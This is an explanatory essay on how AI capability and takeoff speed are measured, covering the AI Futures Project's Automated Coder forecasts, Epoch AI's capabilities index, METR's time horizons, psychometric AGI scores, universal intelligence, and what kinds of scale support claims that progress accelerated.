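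In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the date, one based on AI company revenue and the other on coding speed-up, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at these companies. It gives coding speed-up the most weight. A speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the simplest version of the method extrapolates the amount above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that the speed-up is now 2, the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives a date around May 2028.

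The evidence for these inputs is thin. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the average answer was 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the milestone by about a year, and starting from 4 would bring it forward by eight months.

The doubling time is even less certain. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. But the first figure is a median among staff selected for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the second is a geometric mean. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months, partly out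 of respect for other researchers' impressions.

| Basis for the forecast | What people have observed | What the forecasters judge |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Models' results on METR's tasks | The horizon an Automated Coder needs, and whether growth will accelerate |
| Coding speed-up | Survey answers and METR's study | The true speed-up today, its growth, and the level an Automated Coder implies |
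| Revenue | AI companies' annualised revenue | The revenue that would go with an Automated Coder, and future growth |

Revenue is the easiest of the three to observe but the least direct evidence of coding ability. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Revenue can also rise because a company uses more of its chips to serve customers or earns a higher margin on them.

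All three methods predict similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident because he chose the inputs without working out what dates they would give. However, the same people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them. His colleague Eli Lifland had also seen results from the simple speed-up method before setting his own inputs for it. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than if three independent teams had reached similar dates.

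This model also contains a task share, the percentage of coding tasks that AI has automated. Nobody measures this share, so the AI Futures Project assumes that it follows an S-shaped curve and fits the curve to the estimated speed-up and its growth rate.

The three methods determine when the Automated Coder arrives, but they provide much less information about how quickly AI then becomes as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's forecast for that period depends heavily on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. After seeing results from a then-unpublished evaluation, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. The group also began to simulate the training runs that developers need before they can benefit from better algorithms, which made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower.

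## Single scores built from benchmarks

The AI Futures Project's forecasts draw on METR's time horizons and on Epoch AI's capability index. Each turns a model's test results into one number without needing a list of all cognitive tasks. If such a number reliably tracked what AI can do across all tasks, it would matter much less that nobody can measure the task share.

According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), researchers hoped to measure general ability but designed their benchmarks to show how useful a model was in some practical application. Such a test can be good for comparing two models even if it isn't a fair sample of the world's cognitive work.

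### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is informative only for models of a certain strength. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better of the two. Its later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore place models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's index uses their formula:

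expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The better model is ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12), or about 2 units, above the benchmark's difficulty, and the other is about 1 unit below it, so they are about 3 units apart. On a benchmark with a smaller slope, the same scores imply a larger distance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The same two scores would put the models about 14 units apart on ARC-AGI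 and 37 units apart on WeirdML.

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at first, so a computer estimates them together by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common. For example, if an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark with a slope of 1 and a newer model scores 88%, the newer model is 2 units ahead. If the newer model then scores 27% on a hard benchmark with the same slope and the newest model scores 73%, the newest is another 2 units ahead. The newest model is therefore 4 units above the old one, although they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

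Epoch AI's index is built from 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Epoch AI sets the scale using two arbitrary values, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 for GPT-5. The index ranks models, but how to interpret a ten-point difference is a separate problem.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166. A model's score can change after its release because Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever new results arrive. In November, Epoch AI also adopted a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's score. This change moved the scores of stronger models by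 about one point on average.

The new method can estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current record holder. Lee also calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, meaning it did as well on the mathematics benchmarks as would be expected of a model with an overall score of 170. But in software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so on those figures Fable 5.1 would have been the better choice for a programmer, even though Astra is almost certainly more capable overall.

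For takeoff, the most interesting use of the index is to detect changes in the speed of progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon their method would detect such a change. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. Fable 5.2 is above the recent trend, but Bogaart and colleagues rightly caution that it is one data point.

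Epoch AI's index includes only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, which excludes those that rank models by having people choose between their answers. A model also needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. A highly specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its field, and speed and price don't affect the score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks often lack realism, probably favour mathematics and reasoning, and are far from covering all economically useful tasks.

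### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They paid people with relevant experience to attempt the tasks and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. They estimated the length of tasks that had no successful timed attempt.

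AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. This is the same curve as in Epoch AI's index, with the logarithm of h as the capability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. METR gets the difficulty from timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the scores of AI models.

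METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later corrected a modelling error, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March and reported only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

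METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because few of those tasks take people that long. A strong model passes nearly all the shorter tasks, so its estimated horizon depends on the few long ones. Suppose five tasks take people 16 hours each and β is 1. A model that passes three of them has a horizon of 24 hours, and one that passes four has a horizon of 64 hours. If it passes all five, the curve has no 50% point. A single lucky run can therefore more than double the estimate. Estimates above 16 hours also depend on the assumption that success keeps falling along the same curve for tasks longer than any METR has tried.

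The length of a task also depends on whom METR times. Its workers had the right skills but usually didn't know the project. In one comparison by Kwa and colleagues, such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who maintained it. An AI with a four-hour horizon based on contractors' times might therefore have a horizon of less than an hour based on maintainers' times.

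The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score most of them. An AI with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do two days of a solicitor's work, or of a programmer's work if much of it is finding out what colleagues want. METR chose these fields partly because they matter for AI that speeds up AI research, so the horizon may be more useful for predicting when that feedback loop will start than for measuring general capability.

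### Tests taken from human psychology

Another way to cover all cognitive tasks is to test the abilities behind them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which results on mental tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10% of the "AGI score". The table shows the points GPT-4 and GPT-5 received.

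| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

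Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to favour breadth. They state that the score doesn't directly predict automation, and they leave economic measures to others. Equal gains in score can have unequal economic effects. For example, an AI that gained all ten points for storing new memories and improved at nothing else would go from 57% to 67%. But people in nearly every job have to remember what they learned last month, so this improvement might let AI take over far more than a tenth of paid work. An equally large gain in auditory processing would matter much less to most employers.

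The AGI score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, because the test covers what a well-educated adult knows. Astra's score of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics benchmarks is 20 points above GPT-5's overall score, but this progress could not raise the AGI score.

The OECD's warning that an AI may have only one of two skills that usually go together in people also applies here. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing many narrower abilities within each broad one, but the narrower abilities also come from studies of people.

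Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) presents a similar framework but doesn't calculate a total. It lists eight basic faculties, including perception, learning, attention and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), plus two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI, and the result for each faculty would be the percentage of these adults that the AI outperforms.

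A profile like this keeps information that an average loses. Suppose one AI outperforms 50% of people on all ten faculties, while another outperforms 99% on nine of them and 1% on learning. The averages are 50 and about 89, so the second AI looks far better. But Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. An employer who needs someone to learn a new job might well prefer the first AI.

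DeepMind's framework is mostly a plan. The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and DeepMind says that benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition have large gaps. It also wants private test questions, so that a model can't have seen the answers in training.

### A score that covers every environment

Shane Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors, had proposed a measure with much wider coverage almost 20 years earlier. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything in which the agent can act, observe what happens and receive rewards, such as a board game or a simulated stock market. The measure includes every environment that a computer program could simulate:

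universal intelligence = the sum, over all such environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. The weights also keep the sum finite, even though there are infinitely many environments.

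Nobody can calculate this number, because finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always tell which ones do. Legg and Joel Veness later estimated a version of the measure by testing simple agents on randomly generated programs, but they had to change the definition to avoid this problem.

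A program's length also depends on its language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Suppose agent A gets full reward in environment P and none in Q, and agent B does the opposite. On one machine P takes 10 bits and Q takes 20, so A gets about a thousand times as much credit from these two environments as B. On another machine the lengths are reversed, and so is the ranking. The difference in lengths between any two reference machines is limited, but even a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that any computable agent, however unintelligent, comes close to the highest possible score on some reference machine.

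Universal intelligence covers every computable task, but even if everyone agreed on the machine, its weights would match human work poorly. A program that simulates a hospital with its patients and staff might be millions of bits long, so running a hospital would have almost no weight compared with games too simple for anybody to play. Almost all the work people are paid for would be similarly irrelevant to the result.

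### From the tested tasks to the rest

The table compares the four measures for the same two models. GPT-5's time horizon comes from before METR's correction.

| Measure | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 40 benchmarks | 126 | 150 |
| METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes |
| AGI score | Ten human cognitive abilities | 27% | 57% |
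| Universal intelligence | Every computable environment | Not computable | Not computable |

The three measures that produce a number all rose a great deal, but none weights tasks by their share of the world's thinking. Epoch AI's statistical fit gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, although the questions would be the same.

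This would matter less if the tests were a random sample of cognitive tasks, but researchers choose tasks that they can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that tests scored automatically as pass or fail favour well-defined tasks over messy real work. For example, it is easier to score a program with a set of automatic checks than to score a decision about whether a customer needs the program.

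Researchers also choose tasks on which current models differ, because tasks that every model or no model can do don't help compare them. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark with questions of similar difficulty separates models well, but only within a narrow range of capability. Questions of varied difficulty cover a wider range but give noisier results, because fewer of them are at the right difficulty for any one model. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered, and it counts a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

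Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks. Every model can do 40 of them, no model can do another 30, and models differ on the remaining 30, which make up the benchmark. The best model can do 10 of the benchmark tasks, and then a new model can do 25. The benchmark score rises from 33% to 83%, while the share of all tasks that the best model can do rises from 50% to 65%. The next model might do all 30 benchmark tasks and still do none of the 30 that no earlier model could do.

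Learning from experience may be a real example of such a gap. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both received no points for storing long-term memories, and Burnell and colleagues list learning among the areas with too few benchmarks. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced a test of learning from experience that uses a complicated board game, and that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI seemed to struggle to improve by playing. Paid work depends heavily on this ability, but a model could score much higher on most older benchmarks without it.

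### Whether one general ability explains the results

The best reply to these objections is that a fair sample may be unnecessary. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects. If a single general ability causes this, tests of mathematics and programming may also indicate how good a model is at tasks that nobody has tested. Psychologists make a similar argument for IQ tests, to which Epoch AI compares its index.

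The index reproduces most of the differences between scores. Ho and colleagues measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. But they used these same scores to build the index, so a good fit is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new scores would be.

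Their comparison with METR's time horizons is a better test, because the horizons weren't among the 38 benchmarks. They fitted the relationship between the two measures on about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. The median R² for individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, did worse than guessing the average. The samples were small, but it is impressive that a general index predicted results on METR's software tasks better than a programming benchmark did.

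So a common factor can predict results on a new test. It is less clear how well it would predict results on other kinds of test, because METR's tasks, like the benchmarks in the index, are technical and can usually be scored by a computer. The models were also released over several years, and both measures rose over that time. Among children aged four to sixteen, height predicts vocabulary very well because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds it predicts very little. Similarly, the index might predict that this year's models will beat those of two years ago at almost anything, but be little help in predicting which of this year's models is best at a particular job.

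Models of similar strength already show signs of this. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, also of Epoch AI, in which two factors explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is roughly the general ability that the index measures. Burnham calls the other "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

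The common factor could also come partly from how companies build their models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers may run benchmarks regularly during development to check a model's progress. If every company uses the same tests to guide its work, scores on those tests will rise together, and untested abilities may not improve with them. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that its index would then overestimate their models.

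Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the Epoch index rose by 24 points. Seven of the ten human abilities covered by the AGI scores improved, but memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the index can rise a lot without some broad abilities improving.

A more demanding test of the common factor would use work unlike any existing benchmark, such as supervising a trainee for a month. Researchers would use the index to predict which of several models from the same year would do the work best, then check the prediction against the results. If such predictions kept succeeding, the choice of benchmarks would matter much less. Tests built from paid work are a step in this direction.

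### One system at a time

Even a perfect general score would describe only one system. When it was released, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could do something no language model could. It can't answer questions about history or write software, so it isn't on Epoch AI's index. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists say they use language models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, so what AI can do for these biologists depends on both kinds of system.

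Researchers could get somewhat closer to a collective score with existing data by taking the best result any system has achieved on each benchmark and treating these results as the scores of one imaginary model. In Lee's figures, combining Astra and Fable 5.1 this way gives scores of 170 in mathematics and 167 in software engineering, and neither model achieved both alone. This method would still miss tasks outside the benchmarks, and it would assume that people know which system to choose for each task.

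Outsiders may not know about the best systems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) reports that METR used the Epoch index in its investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to the post, the acceleration is clear only if one includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. With public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once and otherwise kept advancing at the same rate.

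These scores also don't measure how many copies of a system can run. Claude Fable 5.2 would score 174 whether Anthropic had enough chips to run one copy or a billion.

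## Order, distance and ratio on a capability scale

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 19% more capable, because Epoch AI chose where to put zero. If zero were 100 points higher, the scores would be 26 and 50, and GPT-5 would look almost twice as capable. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index, as Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026).

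### What each kind of scale allows

Temperature in Celsius has the same limitation. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both are 18 degrees. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero in Celsius is the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at the lowest possible temperature. On that scale 10°C is 283 and 20°C is 293, so 20°C is about 3.5% hotter.

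An ordinal scale, such as "cold, warm, hot" or the places in a race, gives only an order. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences in number also mean equal differences in temperature. Kelvin is a ratio scale, which has a true zero as well.

| Claim about AI | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| This model is more capable than that one | Ordinal |
| Progress is accelerating, or is twice as fast as before | Interval |
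| AI is ten times as capable, or capability grows by a fixed percentage each year | Ratio |

An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only changes of unit and zero point, and a ratio scale allows only changes of unit. Christiano's definition of slow takeoff refers to doublings, so it needs a ratio scale. World output has one, because zero dollars means no output, but AI capability has no obvious equivalent.

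### The argument that capability has no proper axis

Lewis argues that existing measures of AI can establish order but little more. If one person gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths. This inference has two steps, from the score to skill at such questions, and from that skill to ability at maths. A positive correlation at each step is enough for a conclusion about order, but both steps would have to be almost exact to conclude that the first person is 50% better. Sometimes they are. For example, a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter.

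Lewis's next premise is that the distances on Epoch AI's index come from the curve that its formula assumes. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% is a gain of about one unit of capability, and so is going from 95% to 98%. If equal gains in score meant equal gains in capability, the first gain would be almost eight times as large as the second. The data barely favor either assumption. According to Lewis, Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at the lowest and highest scores, and it fitted about as well as the curve (R² values of 0.864 and 0.868).

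In practice, the choice of curve has very little effect on the overall results. Lewis finds that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple ranking, so he considers this problem relatively minor.

He is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If AI progress slowed but each new benchmark spread a narrower range of ability across its scores, the scores could keep rising as fast as before. Epoch AI's fit can correct for this by estimating each benchmark's slope, but the correction assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape.

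A small departure from that shape can greatly change the distances between models. Suppose two models take both an old and a new benchmark, and score 88% and 95% on the old one. With a slope of 1, they are 0.95 units apart. But if 3% of the old benchmark's answers are wrong, so that a perfect model would score 97%, the same scores put them 1.58 units apart. Their distance sets the scale for the new benchmark, so all later progress on it also becomes about 1.7 times as large. Epoch AI adjusts for such ceilings when it knows about them. Without the assumption of a common shape, the scores determine only the order of the models.

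Joel Michell has similarly criticized psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, because psychologists build measurable distances into their models instead of testing whether traits such as intelligence have them. A traditional IQ test ranks people by total score and then assigns numbers so that the results follow a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 therefore equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

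Michell also points to an oddity in the kind of statistical model behind Epoch AI's index. If every question separated AI models perfectly, so that all models above a threshold answered correctly and all models below it failed, the results would show the models' order but not the distances between them. This is because the distances come from how often models fail at questions near their limit. Lewis suggests a possible answer: these failures carry real information about ability.

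A set of benchmarks with identical slopes would come closer to a true interval scale, because one more unit of ability would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every question. But the scale would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and a model whose odds of success on a programming test are a thousand times higher isn't a thousand times better at programming.

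### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change came at roughly the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Another explanation, suggested by Lewis, is that the index came to give more weight to mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, so that faster progress at these skills looked like faster progress in general. Reasoning models are best at these skills, and most of the many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test them. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those from before 2024.

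He thinks the same thing may have happened to METR's time horizon, which also accelerated in 2024. METR combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress speeds up at about the point where models move from one set to the other. A longer task resembles a chain of short steps, so the same improvement on each step raises scores much more on long tasks than on short ones. If an AI's chance of getting each of ten steps right rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing all ten rises from 35% to 60%.

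Steeper benchmarks wouldn't make progress on the index look faster if Epoch AI estimated their slopes correctly, because in its formula a steeper slope makes the same scores count as a smaller distance. Lewis's explanation also requires the new benchmarks to measure a somewhat different ability. He admits that his evidence is far from conclusive and that the index may have handled the new benchmarks properly.

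Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) argues that the acceleration was real. It tests four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line, meaning no acceleration, fitted best.

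Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. Lewis treats WeirdML as a rough control, since a changing mix of tests couldn't have produced an acceleration on a single benchmark with a low slope. The WeirdML result is consistent with both Epoch AI's explanation and Lewis's.

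The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Epoch AI itself cautions that the three measures that accelerated cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Models very probably started improving faster at this kind of test in 2024, but it remains open whether AI did so across all cognitive tasks.

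The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding of a 1.9-fold speed-up in progress at Anthropic since October 2025, based on Anthropic's version of the index. This finding depends on the same kind of scale. Moving the zero or changing the unit would not change the figure, but if a point near the top of the scale represents about half as much capability as a point lower down, progress has been steady. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

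A large enough acceleration would be obvious without an interval scale, because people can compare some distances directly. In Lewis's example, the difference in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the difference between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, if AI went within a month from GPT-5's level to running whole research laboratories, any sensible scale would show unusually fast progress. But a doubling in the rate of progress is much harder to establish.

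### One version step, measured in minutes and in doublings

Time has a true zero, so a two-hour time horizon on METR's measure is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but it does not necessarily represent twice the capability. After METR's correction, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute step between these two versions would be larger than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

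On a logarithmic scale, the step looks ordinary. The horizon grew 2.45-fold, or about 1.3 doublings. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.5 took about 6.4 doublings, so the new version added about a fifth as many.

Lewis considers the linear reading absurd. In any steady exponential, each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth, so if horizons double every four months, each four months adds as many minutes as all of earlier history. He grants that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and close to the limit of what METR can measure, and that on the 80% horizon the increase was only about 40% as large as all earlier growth.

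He thinks the logarithm is closer to what people mean by ability, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. METR's contractors were many times slower than a project's maintainers, but few people would call the maintainers many times as capable. If the ratio between the two groups' times were the same for every task, timing only maintainers would shorten every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged.

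The horizon also roughly doubles each time the share of METR's tasks that a model completes rises by about six percentage points. The same results can therefore look like steady progress if the vertical axis shows the share of tasks completed, or like exponential growth if it shows the horizon.

Even on the logarithmic scale, equal distances may not be equally hard to cover. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Raising an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although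 both are tenfold increases.

Much of the progress from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which reached about an hour, was over the easy stretch. If this correction makes that progress count for less, the later acceleration becomes larger, which doesn't favour the sceptics about 2024.

The fitted curve can even make the order of models unreliable. Lewis describes editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed. Its 50% horizon then falls by about a quarter, because the curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

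Lewis concludes that economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress, since people already care about money and know what it is worth. One commenter on his post agrees that revenue is a good number, but adds that on its current trend Anthropic will earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. This suggests that a trend can be unsafe to extrapolate even when the quantity, like revenue, has a ratio scale. Another commenter argues that engineers manage without a perfect scale by deciding which outcomes matter, building a model that predicts them from things they can measure, and continuing to check it. This commenter recommends asking narrower questions, such as how likely an AI is to help a bioterrorist make a virus.

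### Growth towards infinity

In some forecasts of takeoff, AI capability could grow faster than any exponential, or even approach infinity by a certain date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines which of these claims depend on how one measures capability.

One of Ord's examples is chess. A lead of 400 points in Elo, the usual rating system, corresponds to odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. Computer chess ratings have risen fairly steadily, so researchers often describe the progress as linear. But if a program gains 40 points every year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 26% a year. The rating is a logarithm of the odds, and Ord sees no clear reason to call either description the right one.

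The table shows what happens to three patterns of growth if one replaces a measure with its logarithm.

| Pattern | On the original measure | On its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% every month | Exponential | A straight line |
| Growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month, and so on | Faster than exponential | Proportional to the square of time, so slower than exponential |
| Growth to infinity by a certain date | Infinite on that date | Infinite on the same date |

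The claim that growth is faster than exponential can thus stop being true after a change of scale, even though the measure still reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose a capability measure A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. Each small step takes a time equal to its size divided by A². These times shrink so quickly that they add up to exactly one year, even though A grows to infinity. The logarithm of A starts at 0 and grows at a rate equal to A. It also reaches infinity after one year, because relabelling the levels doesn't change when the AI reaches them.

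Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. So if one measure goes to infinity by a certain date, the other does too.

Other pairs of measures aren't similar. Suppose an AI does tasks that take an hour each and fails at 1% of them. On average, it works for 100 hours between failures. If the failure rate falls to 0.1%, it works for 1,000 hours, and if the rate reaches zero, the time between failures becomes infinite. Over the same range, its reliability rises only from 99% to 100%. Ord compares this infinity with one in the equations for a black hole that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity, which appeared at the edge of the black hole, came from the coordinates he had used.

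METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of task METR uses, however long the task. It might still be unable to learn from experience, and another AI might solve much harder problems with far less computing power.

These results about infinity describe idealised models. Ord expects real growth to run into limits first, and a finite stretch of data can't show whether a curve would have gone to infinity. His result about "generation time", the time it takes to complete one loop in which AI helps to build a better AI, is more useful in practice. If generation time never falls below some minimum, such as a week, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much it improves with each loop. This condition can be checked by timing the loops, without a scale of capability.

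### Dates and milestones

The length of a takeoff also doesn't depend on the scale, provided that people can identify its start and end. For example, a takeoff in which the task share rises from 20% to 100% in three years lasts three years whichever scale is used.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task share | 20% | 34% | 58% | 100% |
| Doublings since the start | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

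Progress accelerates when measured by the share, from 14 points in the first year to 42 in the last, but is steady when measured in doublings. Takeoff lasts three years on both scales, and would last three years on any other scale that kept capability levels in the same order. Bostrom and Davidson both define takeoff speed as a duration of this kind, so their definitions don't need an interval scale of capability.

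The task share is measured in the pay that people received in 2020, so the 42 points in the last year represent three times as much paid work as the 14 points in the first. But they may not represent three times as large a gain in ability.

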